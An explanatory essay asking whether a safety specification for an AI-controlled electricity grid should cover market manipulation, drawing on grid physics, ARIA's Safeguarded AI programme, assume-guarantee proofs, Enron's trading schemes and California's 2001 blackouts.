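# Should a Safety Specification for Electricity Grid Control Cover Market Manipulation?

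## What is a grid safety specification, and what counts as market manipulation?

A grid safety specification states exactly what must not happen on an electricity grid, such as the frequency leaving a set range or a power line carrying more than its rating. Engineers have worked to such limits for decades. The term has a narrower meaning in guaranteed-safe AI, a proposal to let an AI system control something only after it has been proved to meet a written specification. Balancing a grid was among the first uses its supporters suggested.

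Market manipulation is conduct that distorts a market for gain, such as feeding it false information. It bears on grid safety because most large grids now get their power through markets. The plants that a controller relies on belong to companies, and a company with several plants can sometimes earn more by keeping one idle. The question is whether a safety specification should account for such conduct, or cover only the physics and leave the companies to a regulator. Answering it requires knowing how grids and their markets work, and which kinds of market conduct actually reduce the power supply.

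### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Operators monitor this balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) must routinely keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz, and aims to keep it within 0.2 hertz in normal conditions, according to NESO's *What is frequency?*.

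The frequency changes because the generators in gas, coal and nuclear stations spin in step with the grid. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from their motion, so they slow down. Because they are heavy, they resist this change in speed. This resistance is called inertia, which NESO, in *Energy explained*, compares to a shock absorber. The rate of fall is roughly the frequency times the missing power, divided by twice the energy stored in the spinning machines. If a 1-gigawatt plant fails on a grid whose machines store 150 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency drops by 50 × 1 / (2 × 150), or about a sixth of a hertz, every second. If nothing replaced the missing power, the frequency would pass Britain's lower limit in three seconds. Wind turbines and solar panels do not naturally supply inertia, so the frequency falls faster as they replace the older machines.

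A control room cannot react within three seconds, so the first defence is automatic. NESO's *Frequency response services* describes how the operator pays for some equipment that adjusts continuously, the fastest within one second, and for other equipment that acts only when the frequency crosses a set limit. Reserve follows this automatic response. It consists of plants, batteries or large customers that can change their output or consumption and hold the change while the operator finds a longer-lasting replacement. Some reserve is "spinning", meaning that a plant runs below full output so that it can generate more at once.

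The system operator is responsible for balancing supply and demand and for keeping voltages and the loading of each line within permitted ranges. These ranges, together with the one for frequency, are the grid's operating limits. Adequacy is separate from these limits and means having enough available supply to meet demand. An operator that runs short can still protect the operating limits by load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers on purpose. The frequency can therefore stay within its range while many homes have no power. When areas take turns being disconnected, the outages are called rolling blackouts.

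### Which plants run, and at what price

Dispatch is the operator's choice of which plants run and at what output. In much of the United States, regional system operators make this choice through an auction. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees these markets, explains that plant owners offer power for each hour of the next day and the operator picks the cheapest mix that can meet expected demand. The results are financially binding on the owners. On the day itself, the operator revises the plan every few minutes as demand shifts and equipment breaks.

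The accepted plants all receive one clearing price, set by the most expensive offer that the operator needs (prices differ between places when lines are full). An invented hour shows how this works. Demand is 900 megawatts, and there are four plants:

- Plant A offers 500 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour.
- Plant B offers 300 at $40.
- Plant C offers 200 at $60.
- Plant D offers 200 at $200.

The operator takes all of A and B and half of C. Each plant that runs is paid $60, D stays off, and 300 megawatts remain spare. If one company owns both A and B, C and D can supply only 400 megawatts together. That company is then a pivotal supplier, meaning demand can't be met without it.

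In Britain, by contrast, companies trade with one another until an hour before delivery. NESO then corrects any remaining mismatch through the Balancing Mechanism, which NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes as an almost real-time market. NESO buys increases and decreases in output from individual plants at the price each owner asked. It separates "energy actions", which correct an overall surplus or shortage, from "system actions", which deal with an overloaded line, a voltage problem or a threat to stability. System actions matter for market power because a plant that is tiny on the national scale may be the only one in the right place to relieve a particular line, which makes its owner pivotal for that purpose.

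### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the proposal's standard definition. A guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings and how those surroundings can behave. For a grid, it would include at least the network, the power plants, the demand and the ways equipment can fail.

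The safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), an essay for a general audience, gives two examples for a grid: the voltage must never drop below a certain level, and a certain number of minutes of backup power must always be available. The first is an operating limit, while the second is closer to adequacy and depends on who is willing to supply the backup.

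The verifier is the procedure that shows, in a form others can audit, that the AI system meets the specification within the world model. The strongest result is a proof that covers every input. The verifier may instead produce an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact as computation increases. For a grid, the upper limit might be that, in every version of the model under consideration, the probability that frequency leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz within the next hour is at most one in a million.

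The phrase "in every version of the model" matters because Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle two sorts of uncertainty. Where there are good data, as with the failure rate of a common type of transformer, the model can use probabilities. Where there are none, it can list possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. A model of this second sort is nondeterministic, and a proof about it has to hold for every behaviour on the list.

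Two other clauses of the definition bear on markets. First, the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation, so engineers alone do not decide what belongs in it. Second, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system "and its environment" that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of including too much. Companies that own power plants are part of a grid controller's environment, but whether their conduct is relevant depends on what the specification requires. If it requires only that frequency stay in range, a controller can often comply by shedding load, whatever the companies do. If it requires that customers keep their supply, it is hard to leave the companies' decisions out of the world model.

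*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of Britain's main programme in this field, gives an example of a specification that compares the controller with doing nothing. It limits the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed had the system not acted. On that wording, the controller would still count as safe after a blackout that a supplier's conduct had already made unavoidable.

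### Why ARIA chose the grid, and where the work stands

That programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder that Parliament created. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, is also the lead author of the definition above. He listed balancing electricity grids first among the possible early demonstrations, ahead of supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

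His criteria for an early application explain the choice. The science should be settled, so that the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts. The system should be predictable in principle, lack of trust should be the obstacle to automation, and there should be an existing method to compare against. The potential savings should also be large. Dalrymple put the British operator's spending on balancing at more than £3 billion a year, partly because operators who cannot tell how close they are to a blackout keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready.

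These criteria suit the physics of a grid very well, but the companies on it less well, because there is no settled science for predicting what power traders will do. ARIA's August call for applications, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), listed real-time power dispatch and mentioned storage and renewables as complications, but it did not mention markets. In the same list, however, ARIA did ask for vaccine and drug supply chain specifications informed by public health "rather than by profits".

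The call offered £5.4 million for a first phase of pilot projects, to run until March 2026, and planned a second phase of just over £8 million to build deployable products. The stretch goal was for a real operator to use such a system by 2028. By April 2025 nine teams had funding, according to the University of Oxford (2025). One Oxford project, SAGEflex, deals with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that Britain expects to connect to the grid, which are too numerous for a central operator to dispatch one by one. The researchers want many AI agents to learn to coordinate these devices. System operators have not adopted that technique because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, so the team set out to write rigorous safety specifications and a graded series of test problems.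 *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project page of PSAL Oxford, the laboratory in charge, lists results that include a method for coordinating large populations of devices within network limits and a demonstration that AI data centres could help to steady grid frequency by capping their own power use.

The programme changed course in November 2025, when Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that a dedicated machine-learning effort no longer seemed worth funding. The applications work later moved to cybersecurity. According to the programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped the planned second call for physical applications, let the existing pilots run to their scheduled end, and considered extending a few of them. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. In the revised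 thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann, still names grid balancing and energy dispatch among later applications, and leaves open whether there will be another applications call in 2027, the programme's last year.

In late 2026, the proposal to put a grid under a guaranteed-safe controller has a definition and some test problems, but no deployment is scheduled through ARIA. None of ARIA's stated reasons for the change concerns energy markets, and the change is not evidence that grids are unsuitable. Research continues elsewhere, and *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) trains a controller for devices that steer power between parts of a local network. Safety in the paper means keeping to physical constraints. A built-in correction step turns each proposed action into one that respects the devices' constraints, and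 the paper derives probabilistic bounds to support the controller's safety performance.

### Four kinds of conduct

Discussions of market abuse on grids tend to conflate four things that affect the supply of power very differently.

*Physical withholding* means not offering capacity that could run. In the invented hour, if the company that owns A and B holds back 150 megawatts of B, the operator needs 50 megawatts from D, and the clearing price rises from $60 to $200. If the offers reflect running costs, the company's margin for the hour rises from $26,000 to $114,000, although it sells less. Customers pay more, but nobody loses supply. However, the cushion shrinks from 300 megawatts to 150. If plant C then fails, only 850 megawatts remain to meet a demand of 900, and the operator has to disconnect customers. Without the withholding, 1,000 megawatts would have remained, enough to meet demand.

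*Economic withholding* means offering the capacity at a price too high for the operator to choose it. If the company offers the same 150 megawatts at $250, the clearing price is again $200 and the profit is the same. But when C fails, the operator can accept the $250 offer and keep everyone connected, though at a very high price. This works only if the plant can respond in time. Plant B can, because it is already running, but a large steam unit that was priced out the day before may be cold and need hours to start.

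*False information* covers untrue statements to the operator about what a plant can do or what a customer will need. A company that invents a breakdown is both physically withholding power and lying about it. Claiming to have power that does not exist may be more dangerous, because an operator who counts on it will not look for a replacement. In a scheme named "Get Shorty", Enron, the American energy trader that collapsed in 2001, sold power it did not own and planned to buy it back more cheaply.

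The last kind is *trades that exploit payment rules*, such as Enron's famous "Death Star" scheme. When power was flowing south through a congested part of California's grid, Enron scheduled a delivery north to Oregon and collected a payment for relieving the congestion. It then scheduled the same energy back to its starting point by a route outside California. No power moved, so customers paid for congestion relief that never happened, and the amount of power available stayed the same.

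| Conduct | Does it change the power available? | Does it change who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical withholding | Yes, it removes usable capacity | Yes, prices rise for all buyers |
| Economic withholding | Usually not, if the operator can accept the offer and the plant can start in time | Yes, prices rise for all buyers |
| False information | Sometimes; it always damages the operator's picture of the grid | Usually |
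| Exploiting payment rules | Usually not | Yes, this is its purpose |

The "usually" in the last row matters because there are exceptions. An Enron document also described buying power at $250 and selling it for $1,200, and acknowledged that such exports may have contributed to an emergency declaration in California the day before. Like many trades, this one took advantage of a price difference, but it also sent real electricity out of a state that was short of it. Even Death Star could mislead an operator into believing that the congestion had eased.

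### Market power and the law

Market power is the ability to raise prices profitably above the level that competition would produce. Having it is generally lawful. A company may happen to own the only plant in the right place, and high prices during a real shortage are part of how these markets pay for plants that seldom run. A high offer can also be made in good faith. For example, the owner of a hydroelectric dam may ask a high price for power at noon because they expect to need the water that evening.

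Authorities deal with much of this through market rules, such as caps on the offers of pivotal suppliers. FERC's *RTO in America* treats such safeguards as a condition of relying on competition at all. Manipulation is a separate matter, which the United States prohibited in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 (Campbell 2016, *Electricity Markets*). The American ban centres on fraud and deception, so it applies more readily to a falsely reported breakdown than to an openly high offer. British and European Union rules also cover conduct that holds a price at an artificial level, including some withholding, even when nobody has lied.

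Whether conduct is legal is a poor guide to whether it endangers the power supply. John Forney, the trader behind Death Star, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud for inventing schemes, the best known of which took no power off the grid. An owner who gives proper notice and permanently closes an unprofitable plant normally breaks no law, but the grid loses all of that plant's capacity.

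## What would a purely physical specification guarantee, and what would it assume?

Suppose that the engineers who write a grid specification leave the companies out altogether and put down only the physics. The result is short. Let C be a list of equipment failures, such as the sudden loss of one large plant or one line, and let it include the case in which nothing fails. For every case in C, and at every moment t of the next hour, the specification requires that:

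- 49.5 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.5, where f is the frequency in hertz;
- 0.95 ≤ Vᵢ(t) ≤ 1.05 at every energised point i, where V is the voltage as a fraction of its intended value;
- |Fₗ(t)| ≤ Rₗ on every line l still in service, where F is the power flowing along the line and R is the line's rating.

The specification requires frequency, voltage and line flows to be within bounds now and to stay there after any single failure on the list. The numbers are illustrative. Real rules often allow wider bounds for a short time after a failure, which would make the specification longer but wouldn't change its form.

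The demanding part of a physical specification concerns failures that have not happened. For example, a town might need 1,000 megawatts and have two identical lines to the rest of the grid, each rated at 600. Importing 500 megawatts on each line would overload neither, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 1,000. The specification therefore limits the town's imports to 600 megawatts, and a power plant inside the town has to produce the other 400.

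Grid operators already plan this way. In California, engineers simulate failures at different levels of flow and set each limit at the highest level the grid can survive, according to the *Report on Wholesale Electric Generation Investigation* (2002) from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities. The western standards of the time were stricter than the list above, since they required the grid to withstand the sudden loss of two large facilities.

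The US Federal Power Act, as published by GovInfo, similarly defines "reliable operation" as keeping equipment within its thermal, voltage and stability limits so that a sudden failure does not cause instability or cascading failures across the grid. The definition does not cover whether customers receive electricity.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

No controller can meet even this specification in all circumstances. If ten plants fail in the same second, the frequency will leave its range whatever the software does. So anyone who offers a proof has to offer a conditional one: if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds. Computer scientists call a statement of this form an assume-guarantee contract. Here G is the set of three limits above, and A collects everything that the proof takes for granted about the world outside the controller:

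- The lines really have the ratings and connections that the model gives them.
- No more than one failure on the list happens at a time.
- Demand stays within its forecast range.
- Each plant can deliver the power that the controller schedules from it.
- If the controller orders some customers disconnected, the switches work in time.

The item about plants requires xₖ ≤ aₖ for every plant k, where xₖ is the output that the controller schedules and aₖ is the output that the plant makes available. The controller chooses xₖ, but aₖ depends on the machinery, the fuel supply and the company that owns the plant. For the town with two lines, the assumption is that the local plant has at least 400 megawatts available.

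The proof does not depend on why *a* has a particular value. The equations are the same whether a burst pipe or a trader's decision brings it to zero. The engineer can therefore certify the controller without forming a view about the plant's owner, but the owner can remove the basis for the guarantee while leaving the controller unchanged.

The conditional guarantee "if A holds, then G holds" is also true when A is false. Suppose that the local plant stays shut, the controller has no way to disconnect customers, and a line fails. The remaining line overloads, its protection switches it off, and the town goes dark. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the cases in which the plant is available. An investigator would have to conclude that the controller met its contract, even though the contract did not protect the town.

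### How cutting customers off satisfies the specification

Engineers can make the assumption about plants much weaker by letting the controller shed load, but then some customers may lose power. Suppose again that the local plant is unavailable. The controller disconnects 400 megawatts of customers, so the town imports 600, which either line could carry alone, and every limit in G holds. If the rules tolerate a very brief overload, the controller can instead leave everyone connected and prepare an automatic switch that disconnects the same 400 megawatts as soon as a line fails. On most days no line fails, and everyone keeps their power.

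If the controller can shed load, the specification needs to assume very little about how much power the owners will offer. It must still assume that no more plants will drop out without warning than the list allows, because otherwise the frequency could fall too far before the switches acted. But an owner who withholds a plant from the next day's auction gives the controller hours of notice, and a controller required only to stay within limits can respond by disconnecting people in time.

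Operators shed load for this purpose. CPUC explains in a footnote that California's operator must cut some customers' supply when demand, including a reserve, threatens to exceed supply. Otherwise, a sudden failure could cause uncontrolled blackouts and damage equipment throughout the western grid. The operator therefore starts disconnecting customers while some plants still have power to spare, because it is keeping that power for the next failure. California's operator declared its highest stage of emergency when it expected reserve margins to fall below roughly 2 percent. It first cut off large businesses that had accepted interruptions in return for lower rates, then ordinary customers when that was not enough.

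Customers can be disconnected even when power isn't short overall. In June 2000 the operator disconnected 100 megawatts of customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because of local conditions on the transmission system, although CPUC found no statewide shortage of capacity. The Bay Area was in roughly the same position as the imaginary town.

A controller certified only on operating limits could order disconnections like these and still meet its specification. Standard definitions of reliability allow controlled blackouts. For example, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the United States and Canada, defines operating reliability as the ability to withstand sudden disturbances while avoiding "uncontrolled cascading blackouts" (quoted in PS-Wiki's *Operating Reliability*, 2025).

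Small choices of wording can change whether the specification permits disconnecting customers. The voltage limit above applies at every *energised* point. Without that word, a disconnected street would violate the specification because its voltage is zero, so the controller would not be free to shed load. "Never let the voltage drop below a certain level", one of Dalrymple's examples of a grid specification, can be read either way. If the specification covers only the high-voltage network, most disconnections would not violate it under either wording, because operators usually disconnect customers on local networks while the high-voltage substation above them stays energised and within its limits.

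### Three promises of rising strength

A claim that an AI system "keeps the grid safe" could therefore mean at least three different things.

| Promise | What the proof assumes about power plants | Can the controller keep the promise by cutting customers off? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits are kept | Sudden losses are no larger than those on the list | Yes |
| Limits are kept, and demand is served if plants fail only at random | Plants fail at known rates that have nothing to do with prices | No, beyond an agreed small risk |
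| Demand is served even if owners hold plants back | Owners can hold back only a limited amount at once | No |

Engineers separated keeping equipment within its limits from meeting demand long before anyone proposed to let AI run a grid. NERC's *Definition of "Adequate Level of Reliability"* (2008) lists operating facilities within their ratings and supplying what consumers need as separate items. The second item is adequacy, which NERC (2017) qualifies in its glossary: the system must meet demand "taking into account scheduled and reasonably expected unscheduled outages of system elements".

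That is very close to the promise about random failures. A planner estimates how often each type of plant breaks down, and then shows that the probability of serving all demand is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the public has accepted. The natural reading of "reasonably expected" outages is broken machinery, which does not include withholding, because machinery does not break more often on days when its owner would profit. A planner might stretch the phrase to cover owners who tend to report breakdowns on hot afternoons.

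The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. In a standard example from safety engineering, given by Dalrymple and colleagues, two redundant components each fail with probability 1/n, so both fail with probability 1/n² if the failures are independent. Mechanical failures at two plants in different counties may well be independent, but the plants' availability is not if one trading desk decides whether to offer both.

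Guaranteeing that demand is served even if owners withhold plants requires a nondeterministic model of withholding instead of failure rates. The proof has to show that demand is served in every case of withholding the model allows. No controller can do this if every owner withholds all their plants, so the engineers have to limit the cases the model includes, for instance by capping the total capacity withheld at what the largest single company could withdraw.

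Even a modest boundary can make the promise impossible to keep. In the town with two lines, the owner of the local plant is a pivotal supplier. If W contains just one case, in which this plant stays off, the town can safely import only 600 of the 1,000 megawatts it needs, and better software cannot supply the other 400. Somebody has to build a third line or a large battery, pay some customers to use less, or obtain the legal authority to order the plant to run. So proving the strongest promise largely means proving what equipment exists and who can command it. American reliability standards can't fix the shortage by themselves, because the Federal Power Act bars them from requiring anyone to build new transmission or generation capacity.

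Authority to command generators does not guarantee supply either. In December 2000, the US Department of Energy ordered generators to supply electricity to California's grid operator on request. The order was still in force on January 17, 18 and 21, 2001, when, according to the chronology in CPUC, ordinary customers in Northern California lost power.

A developer who has proved only that a controller keeps the grid within its physical limits can truthfully call that controller "guaranteed safe". Many customers would take this to mean that their lights will stay on, and some would think it holds whatever the power companies do. The developer should state which of these promises the proof covers and what it assumes.

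### Where economics could enter

"The specification should cover market manipulation" is also ambiguous. It could mean changing the world model, or putting a requirement on the controller or on other companies. A verifier could prove different things in each case.

In the world model, the engineers could let the availability of the town's plant take any value from zero to full capacity, instead of assuming that 400 megawatts are available. They would not need to accuse the owner of anything or have a theory of the owner's motives, because they would only be choosing not to rely on the owner. The change would cover an owner who withholds power for profit as well as one who lawfully closes a plant that loses money. It would not cover trades that only exploit payment rules, such as Enron's "Death Star".

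A guaranteed-safe system may need something like this because people adapt to automatic systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if an autonomous car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably low, but this conclusion may fail if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The road and the car would be the same, but the old evidence would no longer describe how people drive. Power traders have much stronger incentives than drivers to study how an automatic controller behaves, and they are paid to act on what they find.

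The specification could require the controller not to reward companies for withholding capacity. One way to write this is that every company must earn at least as much by offering all its capacity as by holding back any amount of it. A controller that simply ran the invented four-plant auction would fail this test, because the company that owned plants A and B earned more by withholding capacity.

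This requirement concerns the controller's own rules, so a verifier could in principle prove that the controller meets it, but there are two practical difficulties. The proof needs assumptions about each company's costs, which the company knows better than anyone else and may have reason to misstate. The controller also might not set the payments, since in many grids the market rules determine who gets paid what and the controller would only choose which plants run.

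Even so, a controller that sets no prices can reward withholding. If it regularly buys emergency power at the last minute on generous terms, generator owners will learn to wait before selling. CPUC suspected something similar in California, where generators sold some power to the operator outside the normal markets. These sales helped to avoid outages, but the regulator thought that last-minute sales hindered the operator and may have been part of a strategy to raise prices.

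The remaining possibility is to require that other companies not manipulate the market. Verifying the controller can't prove this, because the requirement concerns other companies' trading. If the engineers put the requirement into the guarantee, G, the proof can't go through. If they move it into the assumption, A, the proof may go through easily, but they have assumed away the conduct that worried people. A controller might still make manipulation less profitable or help an investigator notice it.

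So an engineer can sensibly reject a clause that forbids manipulation and still accept a world model in which power plants may be unavailable. To reject both, the engineer would also need to argue that serving demand is not the controller's job.

### What Dalrymple's examples cover

Dalrymple's 2025 essay on blackouts indicates which problems the programme's founder expected a grid controller to handle. In one example, a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds reduce the output of renewables. In another, several substations fail at the same time during a cyberattack. In a third, a controller wrongly shuts down a plant when demand is high, and the rule that engineers add to stop this later prevents a necessary emergency shutdown. Dalrymple wants proofs because testing would probably miss some of these combinations. None of the examples involves a company choosing not to sell its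 power.

The essay's method is also physical. Grid specialists, with help from AI, would turn requirements about voltage and backup power into equations that describe the system's physical constraints and relationships. The AI system would then have to prove that its actions keep these quantities within bounds "under all possible operating conditions". Dalrymple adds that the result holds only while the system's setting is consistent with the mathematical model, which operators would check with runtime monitors. "All possible operating conditions" must therefore mean all the conditions in the model, so the proof does not cover what owners do if the model leaves them out.

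The essay's requirement for backup power does depend on owners, but it has the same problem as the voltage limit. A controller running low on backup power could preserve it by disconnecting customers early, as California's operator did to preserve its reserve. To prevent this, the specification would also need a clause about customers.

A cyberattack, however, is a deliberate act by an intelligent opponent. Nobody has reliable probabilities for one, yet Dalrymple expects the guarantee to cover it. So a general rule that human choices fall outside the model can't justify omitting commercial behaviour.

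### GradMAP, a controller trained on physical limits

The most concrete grid work connected with ARIA's programme is a method for coordinating household devices. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trained 1,000 AI agents to manage 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators, with one device in each home. The homes shared a simulated local network, the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test case with 123 connection points. Voltages were supposed to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times their intended value.

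Each agent is a very small neural network. Every fifteen minutes it receives eight numbers, including the time, the state of its device, the current prices and the voltage at its own connection, and it sets how much power the device uses or produces. The agents don't communicate while they operate. They learn to work together beforehand, in a simulation that calculates how a change in any home's power would alter voltages across the network. Training reduces the total cost of all the homes plus a penalty for broken limits, and it raises the penalty for as long as violations persist. Training takes about 15 minutes on one workstation.

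Zhou and colleagues tested the agents on a month of data kept out of training, and they describe one day in detail. Agents trained without the voltage penalty responded only to price. In the expensive afternoon hours, homes used less power and produced more, and the highest voltage on the network reached 1.0862. Agents trained with the penalty cut back the generators and charged more batteries, and the peak fell to 1.0595. The worst violation shrank by about three quarters, from 0.0362 to 0.0095, but did not disappear. The day's total cost rose from $4,452 to $4,724, or about 6 percent.

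Even the improved agents violated the voltage limit on that day, by the standard of the specification at the start. This is not very surprising, because a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The procedure also adjusts the penalty according to the average violation over many simulated days, so an occasional bad hour can still occur. GradMAP trains and tests controllers, but it includes no verifier and proves no guarantee. PSAL Oxford's *Power Systems Control*, a page by the laboratory behind the work, calls the results "safe agent policies". That is reasonable if "safe" means trained with attention to limits, but it would mislead a reader who takes it to mean guaranteed safe.

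*Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) reviews methods that check a learned controller as it runs and can give formal guarantees. But it lists scaling to large power systems and handling uncertainty among the remaining problems.

It would also be unfair to judge GradMAP as a complete guaranteed-safe system. PSAL Oxford lists it as a key output of SAGEflex, the ARIA-funded project on home devices, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026 according to University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. The web version of the paper has no funding statement, so the connection with ARIA rests on the project's own page. One of the project's aims was to extend its software to work with ARIA's planned "gatekeeper", a system that would check agents like GradMAP's and supply the missing guarantee.

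GradMAP's model represents the rest of the electricity system as a single connection point with a fixed voltage, which supplies whatever power the homes lack. Upstream generation can't run short because the model has no upstream generators. The model also omits frequency, a list of equipment failures, and limits on line currents. Zhou and colleagues justify omitting the current limits by saying that voltage is usually the tighter constraint on local networks.

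Its economics are equally simple. The agents cooperate, in that training minimises the homes' total cost, and no home tries to gain at its neighbours' expense. Prices come from a British household tariff that changes every half hour, and the agents cannot affect them. Zhou and colleagues write that their focus is on decision-making "rather than fair profit-sharing or market design". They also set aside how to estimate what a customer would have used without the scheme. A customer who exaggerates that figure can be paid for a reduction that never took place.

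These simplifications are sensible for a thousand homes, which can't move a national price, but they may not hold if many more homes take part. The University of Oxford expects that small adjustments to such devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. Zhou and colleagues name an aggregator, a company that manages many customers' devices together, as one possible user of their method. An aggregator with that much flexibility could hold some of it back when the grid was short of power, just as the owner of a real plant could, and the voltage limits wouldn't prevent it.

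Earlier Oxford research on the same problem also raised the question of payment. In *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the coordination of residential energy flexibility*, Charbonnier (2023) found that cooperating agents could make voltage problems about 43 percent less likely than they were without coordination, though other costs rose somewhat. Charbonnier concluded that cooperation was technically feasible, but that rewarding all the participants for it would require further market mechanisms.

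## Did withholding cause California's rolling blackouts?

California is the obvious place to test whether withholding can cause blackouts, because the state had them on seven days in 2001 and its investigators later obtained hourly records from the power plants. The popular account of the crisis blames power companies for nearly all of it. The records fit that account quite well for some of the seven days and badly for others.

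### From high prices to blackouts

California opened its wholesale electricity markets in March 1998. The state's three big private utilities had sold most of their gas-fired plants and now bought power in daily auctions, while the law capped what most of their customers paid. For two years wholesale power usually cost between $25 and $40 per megawatt-hour. The price began to climb in May 2000 and peaked at $1,500 in December, according to the CPUC.

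The utilities could not pass these prices on because of the cap. At times they paid between 11 and 50 cents per kilowatt-hour for power that they had to resell for 6.7 cents. By January 2001 the two largest, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, were effectively insolvent and had stopped paying for some of their power. A state agency, the California Department of Water Resources, took over the buying. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April.

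Between November 2000 and May 2001, California's grid operator cut customers off on 38 days. On 31 of those days it disconnected only large businesses on interruptible contracts, and on the other seven it also blacked out ordinary customers. Northern California had blackouts on all seven days (January 17, 18 and 21, March 19 and 20, and May 7 and 8), and Southern California only on the four days in March and May.

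People had good reason to suspect withholding. The blackouts came in winter and spring, though Californians use the most electricity on hot summer afternoons. Demand at the time was around 28,000 megawatts, and the state's power plants had a capacity of about 45,000. Some of that capacity is always unavailable because reservoirs run low and plants need repairs, but the grid operator had coped before. In its previous two and a half years, it had declared only one second-stage emergency between November and May. This time it declared 82, along with 39 of the most severe kind, which it had never declared before.

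### What the state regulator measured

The case for blaming the power companies rests mostly on the study that CPUC's staff published in September 2002. It covers five companies that had bought the utilities' old plants: Duke, Dynegy, Mirant, Reliant, and a partnership of AES and Williams. Together they controlled nearly 17,000 of the 45,000 megawatts. For each of their larger plants, in each hour when the operator was cutting customers off, CPUC calculated:

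unused power = capacity − reported outages − reserve obligations − actual output

Power that a company was holding in reserve for the operator therefore doesn't count against it.

CPUC's treatment of outages matters most. During these hours the companies reported, on average, about 35 percent of their capacity out of service, and nearly half on December 7. CPUC thought these rates suspiciously high by historical standards but accepted every report at face value, so a company that invented a breakdown would have lowered its own total of unused power. On this point the method favours the companies, because it misses invented breakdowns, the kind of withholding that is hardest to detect.

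Even so, CPUC found a lot of unused power, nearly all of it in Southern California. In the hours when customers in both halves of the state lost power, the five companies left an average of 861 megawatts unused in Southern California and only 81 in Northern California.

Power from the south reached the north mainly through Path 15, a set of transmission lines in the middle of the state that was often full, which limited how much it could help. To estimate the room left on Path 15 in each hour, CPUC subtracted the highest actual flow from the permitted flow, then subtracted another 200 megawatts as a safety margin. It assumed that unused plants would relieve blackouts in their own half of the state first, and that only the surplus would go to the other half. Repeating the calculation with margins of 50 and 600 megawatts did not change the results for blackouts.

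CPUC concluded that the five companies could have prevented all 16 blackout hours in Southern California and 15 of the 23 in Northern California, or 65 percent. For the businesses on interruptible contracts, the figures were 81 percent of interruption hours in the south and 51 percent in the north. The hourly data for the northern blackouts, grouped here by day, are more revealing than the percentages:

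| Day in 2001 | Blackout hours in the north | Customers' demand cut off (MW) | Unused power that could have reached the north (MW) | Hours avoidable, by CPUC's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | 3 | 500 | 46 to 65 | 0 |
| January 18 | 3 | 500 to 1,000 | 4 to 51 | 0 |
| January 21 | 1 | 101 | 8 | 0 |
| March 19 | 6 | 199 to 496 | 295 to 825 | 5 |
| March 20 | 6 | 149 to 248 | 505 to 768 | 6 |
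| May 7 | 2 | 149 | 394 to 770 | 2 |
| May 8 | 2 | 198 | 922 to 978 | 2 |

The 65 percent figure is an average of two very different situations. The companies' unused power could have prevented 15 of the 16 northern blackout hours in March and May, and none of the seven in January. Southern California had plenty of idle capacity in January too, but Path 15 was close to its limit and could carry hardly any more power.

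CPUC did not accept that the January blackouts were unavoidable. Power from the south might have reached Northern California indirectly, on a separate line from Los Angeles to the Pacific Northwest and then back south, but the study did not examine whether that route had spare capacity. Some of the reported outages might also not have been genuine. Both suspicions are reasonable, but the study's numbers don't support either one.

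### What "avoidable" assumes

CPUC's counterfactual makes the strong assumption that every megawatt the companies had reported as available and had not already committed would have been generated when customers needed it. CPUC acknowledged that it did not try to establish why each plant was idle.

This is a large gap if the question is about withholding. A company might have kept a plant idle to push up prices, but it might also have offered power that the operator didn't take, feared that nobody would pay, or had a cold plant that needed hours to start. Customers lose the same amount of power in each case, but only keeping a plant idle to push up prices is market abuse.

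CPUC also counted bids separately, which somewhat narrows the possible explanations for why the plants did not run. In the hours when both halves of the state were short, the companies reported an average of 778 megawatts as available that they had neither offered to the market nor otherwise sold. CPUC concluded that failure to bid was a major reason the plants did not run, which seems right in general. But the amount the companies failed to bid could differ widely from the amount that went unused. On December 7 they failed to bid about 2,000 megawatts, yet only about 100 went unused, apparently because several plants ran without having bid.

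The calculation also treats each hour separately, although running a plant in one hour can sometimes limit how much it can run later. Pollution rules limited how much some plants could run in a year. If those plants had run at full capacity on every bad day from November, some might have used up their allowance before May. It is hard to judge from the published figures how much this matters.

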